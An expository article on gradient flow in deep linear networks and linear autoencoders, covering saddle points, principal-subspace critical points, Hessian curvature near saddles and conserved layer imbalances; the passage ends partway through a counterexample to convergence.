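# Saddle points and global minima in linear networks and principal subspace learning: what gradient flow avoids

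## Linear networks, principal subspaces and gradient flow

A linear neural network has no activation functions, the nonlinear functions that ordinary networks apply between layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so a network with N layers turns an input vector x into W_N···W_2W_1x. The product matrix W = W_N···W_1 determines what the network computes, so a linear network of any depth can represent only linear maps. Training adjusts the separate matrices W_j, however, and as a function of those weights the training error has infinitely many minima as well as saddle points, where the slope is zero but some nearby points have lower error. The same kinds of points appear when a system learns the principal subspace of its data, the few directions along which the data vary most. A method that only moves downhill could in principle stop at a saddle, but in these systems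 it rarely does. Mathematicians can prove much of the reason, but not all of it.

### One loss, seen in W and in the layers

Let the columns of X be the training inputs and the columns of Y the outputs that the network should produce. The usual measure of error is the square loss,

ℓ(W) = ½‖Y − WX‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. As a function of W this is ordinary linear regression. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and a convex function has no bad places to stop: wherever its slope vanishes, it has reached its lowest value. If the inputs span the whole input space, so that XXᵀ is invertible, there is exactly one minimum, W* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

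Now write the same number as a function of the layers, L(W_1,…,W_N) = ℓ(W_N···W_1). The layers limit the rank of W to r, the smallest of the layer widths (input and output included). Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks*, point out that minimising L is therefore closely related to minimising ℓ over matrices of rank at most r, except that nobody has to write the constraint down. L has also lost convexity. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, give a proof that takes two lines. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W_j is

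(W_N···W_{j+1})ᵀ ∇ℓ(W) (W_{j−1}···W_1)ᵀ,

which contains every other layer as a factor. With two or more layers it is zero when all the weights are zero. If L were convex, the all-zero network would then be optimal, and this happens only in the degenerate case where the best linear fit to the data is the zero map.

### The landscape of ½(xy − 1)²

The smallest example is a network with two layers of one weight each, whose weights are x and y, with a single input equal to 1 and a target equal to 1. The loss is L = ½(xy − 1)². It is not convex, because it is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at their midpoint, the origin.

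The loss ½(xy − 1)² has partial derivatives y(xy − 1) and x(xy − 1), which both vanish only when xy = 1 or x = y = 0. The points where xy = 1 form a hyperbola with two branches, and the loss is zero all along it. Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) introduce the subject with this example in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, and they check the origin, where the loss is ½, by stepping away from it in two directions. The loss is ½(1 − ε²)² at (ε, ε), slightly less than ½, and ½(1 + ε²)² at (ε, −ε), slightly more, so the origin is a saddle. Along either axis the loss stays at ½, and it is below ½ only where 0 < xy < 2.

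Regression on the single number w = xy would have one minimum, at w = 1, and no saddle. Splitting w into the factors x and y turns that minimum into the curve xy = 1 and adds a saddle at the origin.

The curve comes from a symmetry, since multiplying x by any nonzero number g and dividing y by g leaves their product unchanged. With matrices, replacing W_1 by GW_1 and W_2 by W_2G⁻¹ leaves W_2W_1, and therefore the loss, unchanged for any invertible matrix G of the hidden layer's size. In deeper networks every hidden layer has its own G. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, conclude that no global minimum is isolated and that the set of these minima is unbounded, with dimension at least the sum of the squares of the hidden widths.

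This symmetry does not account for every minimum, because G cannot change the rank of a layer. A hidden unit that receives an irrelevant input but has zero outgoing weight raises the rank of W_1 without changing W. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the full set of minima for two layers. The set is large enough to include weights for which the hidden activities for the training items, plotted as points, outline an elephant, with no effect on the output.

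### Principal subspaces and the narrow autoencoder

Suppose the n data points have mean zero. Their covariance matrix is C = XXᵀ/n. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the data, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The principal subspace of dimension k is the span of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

The singular value decomposition gives the same information without forming C. It writes any matrix A as USVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal with entries σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0, the singular values. For the data matrix X, the columns of U are the principal directions, and σ_i² is n times the i-th eigenvalue of C. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, keeping the k largest singular values of A with their singular vectors and setting the rest to zero gives the rank-k matrix closest to A in the Frobenius norm. The squared error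 is the sum of the discarded σ_i². For example, if A has singular values 3, 2 and 1, its best rank-2 approximation has squared error 1, and its best rank-1 approximation has squared error 4 + 1 = 5.

A linear autoencoder is a two-layer linear network trained to reproduce its input, so Y = X. The encoder W_1 maps m inputs to k < m hidden units, and the decoder W_2 maps these back to m outputs. Since W = W_2W_1 has rank at most k, so does the reconstruction WX, and by Eckart–Young it can come no closer to X than the rank-k truncated singular value decomposition of X. This truncation equals U_kU_kᵀX, where the columns of U_k are the first k principal directions. The network can represent U_kU_kᵀ, the orthogonal projection onto the principal subspace, because it has rank k. If XXᵀ is invertible and the singular values of X satisfy σ_k > σ_{k+1}, no other W does as well. The restriction k < m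 is essential because with k = m the network could set W to the identity and learn nothing about the data.

Ordinary regression has the same structure when the inputs are uncorrelated and scaled so that XXᵀ = I. The loss is then ½‖W − W*‖² plus a constant. With a bottleneck of width r, it is smallest when W is W* truncated to its top r singular values.

The symmetry from the toy example limits what the autoencoder learns. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, spell it out: the encoder GU_kᵀ with the decoder U_kG⁻¹ is optimal for every invertible G, so training finds the subspace but not the individual principal directions within it. (A penalty on the squared size of the weights removes most of this freedom, and the decoder's left singular vectors then are the principal directions.)

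Some versions tie the two layers by setting W_1 = W_2ᵀ. Tying does not raise the minimum loss, because the best W is a symmetric projection, as *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) notes, but it can make the landscape worse. For example, with one hidden unit and data that do not span their space, the weight vector w can be orthogonal to every data point, so that the reconstruction is zero. Adding a small εa to w, with a in the span of the data, changes the squared error on a point x by ε²(a·x)²(‖w‖² − 2) to leading order. When ‖w‖² exceeds 2, no small change lowers the loss, so w is a local minimum well above the global one. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) establishes the general version and shows that gradient flow can get stuck at such a minimum if the initial weights are large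 enough. Any claim that training reaches the global minimum therefore needs conditions on the data and on how the layers share weights.

### Gradient flow

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights θ by −η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L is the vector of partial derivatives and η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, a continuous motion that obeys

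dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

The flow is easier to analyse because it has no step size. By the chain rule, dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖², so the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. It never rises, and it stops falling only where the gradient is zero.

In the toy example the flow is dx/dt = y(1 − xy) and dy/dt = x(1 − xy), so each weight scales the speed of the other. The loss obeys dL/dt = −2(x² + y²)L, whereas training the single number w directly would give dL/dt = −2L. Factoring w as xy therefore multiplies the speed by x² + y², which is 2 at the point (1, 1) and only 0.0002 at (0.01, 0.01). The product xy takes about 4.6 units of time to reach ½ from x = y = 0.01, and about 9.2 from x = y = 0.0001. The unfactored w takes 0.7 units to get from 0 to ½.

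Gradient flow does not share all the symmetries of the loss. Wendin and Altafini show that an orthogonal G, which only rotates or reflects the hidden layer, maps one path of the flow to another. A G that rescales the layer generally does not. Two starting points with the same product matrix can therefore follow different paths and end at different minima.

### Where the flow can stop

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. Gradient flow is stationary at exactly these points. A critical point is a local minimum if no nearby point has lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere does. A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

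The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, often distinguishes minima from saddles, since its eigenvalues measure how the loss curves in different directions. For ½(xy − 1)² the Hessian has rows (y², 2xy − 1) and (2xy − 1, x²). At the origin its eigenvalues are −1, along the direction (1, 1), and +1, along (1, −1). The negative eigenvalue makes the origin a strict saddle. On the curve xy = 1 the eigenvalues are x² + y² and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change. When some eigenvalues are zero and none are negative, the Hessian can fail to show whether a point is a minimum or a saddle. Wendin and Altafini give the example x⁴/4, which has its global minimum at 0 although its second derivative is zero there. With a third layer, the toy network has loss ½(xyz − 1)², whose second derivatives are all zero at the origin. The origin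 is still a saddle, but it is non-strict because the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, and the loss falls only at third order. Such saddles cause much of the difficulty in the theory of deep linear networks.

In the two-weight example, the flow can converge to a saddle. If the weights start on the line y = −x, they stay on it and x obeys dx/dt = −x(1 + x²), so the flow converges to the origin. From any other start, the sum s = x + y is nonzero. It obeys ds/dt = (1 − xy)s, so it keeps its sign, and its magnitude grows near the origin, where 1 − xy is close to 1. The flow therefore cannot converge to the origin from these starts. The line y = −x is thus the stable set of the origin, the set of all starts from which the flow converges to it.

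"Almost every start" means all starting points except a set of volume zero, such as a line in the plane. Initial weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution land in such a set with probability zero. The exceptional starts still exist, and some are easy to pick by hand, such as setting all the weights to zero. Escape from the saddle can also be slow, because a flow that starts very near the line first approaches the origin and leaves it only slowly.

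### Why researchers study linear networks

Deep linear networks are useful as a solvable model of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare them to the harmonic oscillator in physics. These networks are linear in their input but highly nonlinear in their weights, and they keep several behaviours of real deep learning, including landscapes full of saddles, abrupt transitions during training and a strong dependence on the initial weights. As long as no layer is too narrow, depth adds nothing to what a linear network can represent, so any effect of depth must come from the learning dynamics. For this reason, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) treats these networks as a tractable model of depth specifically. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that theorists should exhaust what the layered structure can explain before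 turning to activation functions, because the feedback between layers, already visible in the equations for x and y, accounts for sudden gains in skill and several other phenomena of nonlinear networks. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses the model to get closed formulas for how networks form their own features.

A linear autoencoder finds only structure that shows up in the covariance. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* describes data with a hidden direction that a linear autoencoder misses and a nonlinear one can find. Nonlinear networks may also lack the benign landscape of linear ones. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, proved that in most cases even the slightest nonlinearity in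 a one-hidden-layer network produces local minima that are not global. Their theorem does not establish how often training ends in one, but it is a good reason not to extend a theorem about linear networks to nonlinear ones without a separate argument.

Even for linear networks the theory has gaps, which are easier to locate if we split the problem into three questions. The first is whether gradient flow converges to a single point. A falling loss does not guarantee this, since the weights could in principle drift forever. The second is whether the limit, if there is one, is a global minimum, a strict saddle or a non-strict saddle. The third is how fast the flow converges, given that the weights move slowly near a saddle.

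## Critical points as incomplete principal component solutions

If gradient flow converges, it converges to a critical point, so the critical points include every point where training could end. For the square loss, the product matrix at each critical point reproduces some singular components of the target exactly and omits the rest. Only the points that keep the strongest components are minima, and with two layers all the others are strict saddles.

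### From the data to a single matrix

The loss ½‖Y − WX‖² involves both inputs and outputs, but a change of variables turns it into the distance from one matrix. Suppose that XXᵀ is invertible and let P be its symmetric square root, so that P² = XXᵀ. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, expand the square and find

½‖Y − WX‖² = ½‖M − WP‖² + a constant, where M = YXᵀP⁻¹.

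Multiplying by the invertible matrix P does not change the rank of W. Replacing W_1 by W_1P therefore matches the critical points of the original loss one to one with those of

L(W_1, W_2) = ½‖M − W_2W_1‖²,

and it matches minima with minima and strict saddles with strict saddles. It does not match the paths of gradient flow, unless XXᵀ = I, because the flow depends on the scale of each layer. For an autoencoder, where Y = X, the matrix M is P itself. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the data and its eigenvalues are the singular values of X.

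### What the two stationarity equations imply

Write R = M − W_2W_1 for the residual, the part of M that the network fails to reproduce. The gradient of L is zero when

R W_1ᵀ = 0 and W_2ᵀ R = 0.

With W = W_2W_1, multiplying the left equation by W_2ᵀ from the right gives R Wᵀ = 0, and multiplying the right equation by W_1ᵀ from the left gives Wᵀ R = 0. Every row of W is therefore orthogonal to every row of R, and every column of W is orthogonal to every column of R.

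Now take a singular value decomposition of W and another of R. Because of the orthogonality, the left singular vectors of the two matrices together form one orthonormal set, and so do the right singular vectors. Since M = W + R, the two decompositions add up to a singular value decomposition of M. Each singular component of M, meaning each term σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, therefore lies wholly in W or wholly in R. The network keeps some components at full strength and drops the rest, and the loss ½‖R‖² is half the sum of the squared singular values that it drops. (If M has repeated singular values, its decomposition is not unique, and the statement holds for one of the possible decompositions.)

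For the autoencoder, this means that W at a critical point is the orthogonal projection onto the span of some principal directions. Principal component analysis uses the top k directions, but a critical point can have any k of them, or fewer.

The same argument works for any number of layers. At a critical point of an N-layer network, the gradients with respect to the first and last layers are both zero. Multiplying each gradient by the transpose of its missing layer again gives R Wᵀ = 0 and Wᵀ R = 0, so adding layers creates no new products or loss values at critical points. Conversely, Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022) prove in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* that, under mild conditions on the data, for every set of components no larger than the narrowest layer, some critical point keeps exactly that set.

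Weights whose product has this form are not always critical, though. In the toy loss ½(xy − 1)², the point x = 0, y = 1 has the same product, 0, as the saddle at the origin, but its gradient is not zero. Factorisations of the same W can differ in this way only when W has lower rank than the layers allow. If W has full rank r, either all of its factorisations are critical or none are. Trager and colleagues call the critical points in this full-rank case pure, because they already exist for ℓ on the set of matrices of rank at most r. They call a critical point spurious if it arises only from the factorisation, as the origin does in the toy example.

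### Seven choices for diag(3, 2, 1)

If M = diag(3, 2, 1) and the hidden layer has width 2, the product has rank at most 2. It can therefore keep zero, one or two of the three components, which gives seven choices. The table lists these choices in order of decreasing loss and names each component by its singular value.

| Components kept | Loss | Fewer than two kept? | Weaker one kept, stronger one dropped? |
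|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | yes | no |
| 1 | 6.5 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 2 and 1 | 4.5 | no | yes |
| 3 | 2.5 | yes | no |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | no | no |

Keeping 3 and 1, for example, drops only the singular value 2, so the loss is ½ · 2² = 2. The last row is the global minimum, by the Eckart–Young theorem.

The seven losses here are all different, but two choices of singular values can give the same loss. With singular values 5, 4 and 3, keeping only 5 gives a loss of 12.5, and so does keeping 4 and 3, because 25 = 16 + 9. Wendin and Altafini assume this does not happen, so each critical value corresponds to only one choice.

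In this example, only the choice "none" corresponds to a single point, the origin. Every other choice corresponds to an unbounded family of weights, because of the symmetry under invertible matrices G. The global minima form two separate pieces, one for each sign of the determinant of G, just as the curve xy = 1 has two branches. Trager and colleagues show that, in general, the factorisations of a product of full rank r form 2^b connected pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers of width exactly r, so the set is connected if every hidden layer is wider than r.

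### Two ways down from a saddle

The table contains two kinds of defect, and each provides its own way to lower the loss.

Suppose the network keeps 3 and 1. One hidden unit carries the component 3 and the other carries the component 1, with incoming and outgoing weights both equal to (0, 0, 1). Rotate both weight vectors of that second unit together towards the dropped component, to q = (0, sin θ, cos θ). The product becomes diag(3, 0, 0) + qqᵀ, and the loss is

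2 − sin²θ.

Any small rotation lowers the loss. After a quarter turn the loss is 1, and the unit is aligned with the component of strength 2 but still has strength 1. Raising its strength to 2 brings the loss to the global minimum of 0.5. In general, rotating a kept component of strength σ_j towards a dropped one of strength σ_i changes the loss by −σ_j(σ_i − σ_j) sin²θ, which is negative exactly when the dropped component is stronger. At the global minimum, rotating the kept component of strength 2 towards the dropped one of strength 1 raises the loss to 0.5 + 2 sin²θ.

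Now suppose the network keeps only 3. The second hidden unit is idle, with all its weights at zero. Give it incoming and outgoing weights (0, ε, 0). This adds ε² to the middle diagonal entry of the product, and the loss becomes

½(2 − ε²)² + ½ = 2.5 − 2ε² + ε⁴/2.

It falls immediately and reaches 0.5 when ε² = 2. Both weight vectors have to change, because a unit with zero outgoing weights contributes nothing, regardless of its incoming weights.

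A choice other than the k strongest components either keeps a weaker component in place of a stronger one or, if M has enough nonzero components, leaves a hidden unit idle. Some choices do both, such as keeping 2 alone. In either case the loss falls at second order, so with two layers every critical point that is not a global minimum is a strict saddle. (In deeper networks the growth of a missing component can take place at third or higher order, so that some of the saddles with too few components are non-strict.)

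The two constructions also give the number of independent downhill directions, which is the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian. Each pair of a kept component and a stronger dropped one contributes one direction, which is the count that Trager and colleagues prove for products of full rank. Each idle unit adds one direction for each dropped component. In the order of the table, the seven choices have 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 downhill directions.

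Baldi drew attention to this pattern in an early conference paper, noting that saddles with lower loss have fewer directions of escape and so are harder to leave. The pattern has exceptions. Suppose M has singular values 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, with width 2 as before. Keeping 10 and 1 gives a loss of 14.5 and leaves three downhill directions, since 1 can rotate towards 4, 3 or 2. Keeping 4 and 3 gives a higher loss of 52.5 but leaves only two.

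### The theorems for two layers and for any depth

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, gave the original version of this description. For linear networks with the square loss, they showed that the minimum is unique, up to the symmetry of the hidden layer, and corresponds to the projection onto the span of the first principal vectors of a covariance matrix. They assumed one hidden layer, narrower than the input and the output, which have the same size. They also assumed that XXᵀ and XYᵀ are invertible and that Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ has distinct eigenvalues. Since Σ = MMᵀ, the last condition requires that the singular values of M all differ.

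Baldi and Hornik also stated without proof that deeper linear networks have no false minima. Kawaguchi proved this in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) for any number of layers and any widths. If XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, the output dimension is no larger than the input dimension, and the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct, then every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle.

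The assumptions about the data usually hold when the data has some randomness and at least as many examples as input dimensions, because rank-deficient matrices form a set of measure zero, as Achour and colleagues point out. For two layers, the derivation above doesn't use distinct singular values, which only guarantee that each critical point belongs to one definite set of components. The assumption that the layers vary independently matters more. Tying the layers removes some of the directions along which the loss could fall, so the tied autoencoder described in the previous section can have a false minimum without contradicting the theorem.

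Kawaguchi's theorem describes the shape of the loss and does not by itself establish where gradient flow ends. It rules out local minima that are not global, which would trap the flow from a whole region of starting points, but it does not rule out saddles.

### How steeply the loss falls near a saddle

Near a strict saddle, a small displacement along an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue λ grows like e^{|λ|t}, so the size of λ determines how fast the flow leaves. Valavi, Liu and Ramadge (2020) computed the eigenvalues exactly in *The Landscape of Matrix Factorization Revisited*, and a two-by-two block shows where they come from.

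Take a hidden unit that carries a kept component of strength σ_j, with outgoing weights of length s and incoming weights of length σ_j/s. Add a small amount a of the dropped vector u_i to the outgoing weights and an amount b of v_i to the incoming ones. To second order, the loss changes by

½(σ_j²/s²) a² + ½ s² b² − σ_i ab.

The corresponding block of the Hessian has rows (σ_j²/s², −σ_i) and (−σ_i, s²). Its determinant is σ_j² − σ_i², which does not depend on s, so the block has a negative eigenvalue whenever the dropped component is the stronger one. For s = 1 the smaller eigenvalue is

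(σ_j² + 1)/2 − √(σ_i² + ((σ_j² − 1)/2)²).

Valavi and colleagues give this formula for the most negative eigenvalue when the outgoing weights are orthonormal and no unit is idle. In that case, σ_i is the strongest dropped component and σ_j is the weakest kept one.

The trace σ_j²/s² + s² grows without limit as s tends to zero or infinity. Since the determinant is fixed, the negative eigenvalue then shrinks towards zero. For the saddle of diag(3, 2, 1) that keeps 3 and 1, the eigenvalue is −1 at s = 1, about −0.03 at s = 10 and about −0.0003 at s = 100. All these points are strict saddles with loss 2. The most negative eigenvalue at a strict saddle can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero, as Valavi and colleagues prove in general for hidden layers narrower than the input and output.

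An idle hidden unit, with zero outgoing weights, can have the same effect if it has a large incoming weight c from an input direction that M maps to zero. If it is the only hidden unit, the most negative Hessian eigenvalue is c²/2 − √(σ_1² + c⁴/4), where σ_1 is the largest singular value of M. With σ_1 = 3, this is −3 at c = 0 and about −0.09 at c = 10.

In both cases the weights on one side of a unit are much larger than those on the other. The weights are balanced when W_2ᵀW_2 = W_1W_1ᵀ, and gradient flow preserves this condition, as the next section explains. At a balanced saddle s² = σ_j, and the eigenvalues of the block are σ_j − σ_i and σ_j + σ_i. Valavi and colleagues find that the most negative eigenvalue is the weakest kept component minus the strongest dropped one if no unit is idle, and minus the strongest dropped component if some unit is. For diag(3, 2, 1) this eigenvalue is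 −3 for the choices "none", 1 and 2, −2 for the choices 3 and "2 and 1", and −1 for "3 and 1".

These formulas give a uniform bound on the lowest eigenvalue at balanced saddles. If all k units are in use but they don't capture the top k components, the strongest dropped component is at least σ_k and the weakest kept one is at most σ_{k+1}. If a unit is idle, the lowest eigenvalue is at most −σ_k. Every balanced saddle therefore has an eigenvalue of −(σ_k − σ_{k+1}) or lower. The same gap, σ_k − σ_{k+1}, makes the principal subspace unique, and when it is small the subspace is both slow to find and poorly determined.

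### The symmetric version

For a symmetric matrix A with no negative eigenvalues, one factor is enough. The loss is

F(U) = ¼‖A − UUᵀ‖²,

where U has k columns, and its gradient is (UUᵀ − A)U. At a critical point AU = U(UᵀU). Choose an orthogonal matrix Q that diagonalises UᵀU, and replace U by UQ, which leaves UUᵀ unchanged. The columns are now orthogonal to each other, and the equation reduces to Au = ‖u‖²u for each column u. A column is thus either zero or an eigenvector of A whose squared length equals its eigenvalue. So UUᵀ keeps some eigencomponents of A and drops the others, and the loss is a quarter of the sum of the squared eigenvalues dropped. For A = diag(3, 2, 1) and k = 2 the seven losses are half of those in the table. If A had a negative eigenvalue, no U could keep its component, since a squared length is never negative.

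Gradient flow on F is the two-layer flow started from W_2 = U and W_1 = Uᵀ. The two layers remain transposes of each other, and U follows dU/dt = (A − UUᵀ)U. These weights are always balanced, so there are no nearly flat saddles with one very large and one very small layer. The set of global minima is also bounded, because the only remaining symmetries are those given by orthogonal matrices Q.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, use this to map the whole space of weights when the rank of A equals k. A then has only k nonzero components, so every saddle is missing at least one of them. They divide the space into three regions. Near the saddles, the loss has negative curvature. Near the global minima, it curves upwards, but only along certain directions, because rotations by Q leave it unchanged. Everywhere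 else, the gradient is large. They conclude that gradient descent and several related algorithms reach a global minimum in polynomial time without a carefully chosen starting point.

Their general theory also explains why there must be a saddle at U = 0. The loss is the same at U and UQ, so the gradient at UQ is the gradient at U multiplied by Q. When U = 0, U and UQ are the same point, so the gradient there must be unchanged by every Q, which is only possible if it is zero.

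### Other convex losses

The results so far rely on the square loss. Trager and colleagues show that if ℓ is another smooth convex function of the product, such as the cross-entropy loss used for classification, a critical point whose product has rank below r is still either a global minimum or not a local minimum. If ∇ℓ(W) = 0, the point is a global minimum because ℓ is convex. Otherwise, there are weights arbitrarily close to it that have the same product, and therefore the same loss, but a nonzero gradient with respect to the weights. The loss can decrease from there, so the original point is not a local minimum. In the toy example, (ε, 0) has the same loss as the origin, and increasing y from there lowers it.

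A false minimum must therefore have a product of full rank r, and that product must already be a false minimum of ℓ on the set of matrices of rank at most r. If the narrowest layer is the input or the output, that set contains all matrices of the right size, so it is convex, and ℓ has no false minima on it. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, had already proved this directly, for any depth and with no assumptions on the data. The result covers a linear classifier of any depth if each hidden layer has at least as many units as there are classes.

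Differentiability is essential here. Laurent and von Brecht give an example with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, and the convex loss f(x, y) = |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1, which has a kink at x = 0. When the incoming weight is 0 and the outgoing weights are (1, 0), the loss is 0. Changing the incoming weight to w and the outgoing weights to (1 + a, b) gives a loss of |w|(1 + a) − wb for small changes. This is never negative because |b| is smaller than 1 + a, so the point is a local minimum with loss 0, while the global minimum is −1.

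With narrow hidden layers, even a smooth quadratic loss can produce false minima. Consider two inputs, two outputs and one hidden unit, with

ℓ(W) = ½[(w_11 − 2)² + (w_22 − 1)² + c w_12² + c w_21²].

For c = 1 this is the ordinary square loss with M = diag(2, 1). Keeping the component 1 costs 2, while keeping the component 2 costs 0.5. From the product diag(0, 1), rotate the hidden unit towards the stronger component by giving it outgoing weights (ε, 1) and incoming weights (ε, 1). The loss becomes

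2 + (c − 2)ε² + ε⁴/2.

For c = 1 the loss falls, as the earlier analysis predicts. For c > 2 it rises, because the rotation makes off-diagonal entries nonzero, which adds more to the loss than the better fit to w_11 removes. Unequal changes to the two weight vectors do not lower the loss either, and the point is a local minimum for c > 2.

Ordinary regression data cannot produce this situation, because the input covariance rescales M from one side only, and the change of variables with P removes that rescaling without changing any rank. This does not work for weights that differ from entry to entry. Trager and colleagues tested how common the problem is by applying a random linear change of coordinates to the nine entries of a 3×3 matrix and then minimising the resulting quadratic loss over matrices of rank one. Of 2,000 random cases, 597 had a single local minimum, 1,005 had two, 365 had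 three and 33 had four. The ordinary square loss has a single local minimum for almost every target.

Networks with a single output are an exception at any hidden width. The same paper shows that, for these networks, every critical point of a smooth convex loss is either a global minimum or a point where the product of the weight matrices is zero.

In the example with c = 3, gradient flow from any start close enough to the false minimum leads to a loss of 2, and together these starts have positive volume. The claim that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start is therefore false in this example, so any proof of it for other cases has to use the square loss or sufficiently wide layers.

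## Why the flow converges: conserved imbalance and analytic losses

Gradient flow can converge only to a critical point, but this does not guarantee that it converges. *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (Chitour, Liao and Couillet, 2018) notes that the weights could grow without bound, or stay bounded but drift forever among a continuum of critical points. A conservation law rules out the first possibility, and a theorem about analytic functions rules out the second.

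A falling loss does not keep the weights bounded on its own, because the set of global minima is itself unbounded.

### The conservation law

Each layer moves along minus its gradient, so

dW_j/dt = −(W_N···W_{j+1})ᵀ ∇ℓ(W) (W_{j−1}···W_1)ᵀ.

Multiply this equation by W_jᵀ from the right. Then take the same equation for layer j + 1 and multiply it by W_{j+1}ᵀ from the left. Both right-hand sides become −(W_N···W_{j+1})ᵀ ∇ℓ(W) (W_j···W_1)ᵀ, so

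W_{j+1}ᵀ (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_jᵀ.

Adding the transpose to each side turns the left side into the time derivative of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} and the right side into that of W_jW_jᵀ. The imbalance

D_j = W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ

therefore never changes along the flow. The derivation uses nothing about ℓ except that it has a gradient, and Cohen and Razin state the law for losses that include logistic regression as well as the square loss.

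The conservation law comes from the same symmetry that makes the set of minima unbounded. In the toy example ½(xy − 1)², this symmetry moves the weights in the direction (x, −y). The loss does not change in that direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to it. The flow therefore satisfies x dx/dt = y dy/dt, so y² − x² is constant.

Each D_j is symmetric, so a hidden layer of width d gives at most d(d + 1)/2 conserved quantities (Wendin and Altafini). Taking the trace of D_j shows that ‖W_{j+1}‖² − ‖W_j‖² is also constant, so no layer's norm can grow unless the norms of all layers grow.

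In the toy example, the conservation law also determines which minimum the flow reaches. Starting from (2, 0), the difference x² − y² stays at 4, and the flow goes to the branch of xy = 1 where both weights are positive. The only point on that branch with x² − y² = 4 is roughly (2.06, 0.49).

### From a bounded product to bounded layers

For two single weights with product w = xy and x² − y² = c,

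x² + y² = √(c² + 4w²),

so a bound on the product bounds both weights. Two weight matrices behave in much the same way. Replace W_1W_1ᵀ by W_2ᵀW_2 − D in WWᵀ = W_2W_1W_1ᵀW_2ᵀ, and the result is

WWᵀ = (W_2W_2ᵀ)² − W_2DW_2ᵀ.

Let s be the largest singular value of W_2 and u the corresponding left singular vector. Multiplying the equation by uᵀ from the left and by u from the right gives s⁴ ≤ ‖W‖² + ‖D‖s², and hence

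s² ≤ ‖W‖ + ‖D‖.

Since D is constant, W_2 can only become large if W does, and the constant difference ‖W_2‖² − ‖W_1‖² extends the bound to W_1.

For N layers, Bah and colleagues repeat the substitution. Replacing W_1W_1ᵀ inside WWᵀ creates the factor (W_2W_2ᵀ)². Replacing W_2W_2ᵀ in turn creates (W_3W_3ᵀ)³, and so on up to (W_NW_Nᵀ)^N. Each replacement also leaves terms that contain some D_j, but these have at most 2N − 2 weight matrices as factors, whereas the main term has 2N. If s is now the largest singular value of W_N, then s^{2N} is at most ‖W‖² plus a polynomial in s of degree 2N − 2. For large s the left side would win, so s is bounded as long as ‖W‖ is. Every layer satisfies

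‖W_j‖ ≤ C_j‖W‖^{1/N} + C_j′,

with constants that depend only on the starting weights.

It remains to bound W. Since the loss never rises, ‖WX − Y‖² never exceeds its initial value, which bounds WX. Bah and colleagues then bound W by writing W = (WX)Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, where the inverse exists because they assume XXᵀ has full rank.

Assuming that XXᵀ has full rank simplifies the proof, but the flow converges without this assumption. If XXᵀ is singular, some input direction v is orthogonal to every training input, so the loss does not depend on Wv. The gradient ∇ℓ(W) = (WX − Y)Xᵀ is zero in the direction v, so W_1v never changes. The flow changes only the part of W_1 that acts on the span of the data, where the covariance has full rank. Chitour and colleagues remark that one can reduce rank-deficient data to a smaller problem in this way.

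### A bounded path that circles forever

Bounded weights must keep coming back close to at least one point, but they need not converge to it. If all critical points were isolated, a bounded flow would have to converge to one of them. In a linear network, the critical points form continuous families, and the weights could in principle drift along such a family without ever converging.

Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved in the early 1980s that a bounded path of gradient flow converges to a single critical point if the function is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. The square loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so it is analytic.

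Having derivatives of all orders is not enough. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, give an explicit counterexample of a type known as the "Mexican hat". In polar coordinates (r, θ) it is zero on and outside the unit circle, and inside the circle it is

f = e^{−1/(1−r²)} [1 − a(r) sin(θ − 1/(1−r²))], with a(r) = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴).

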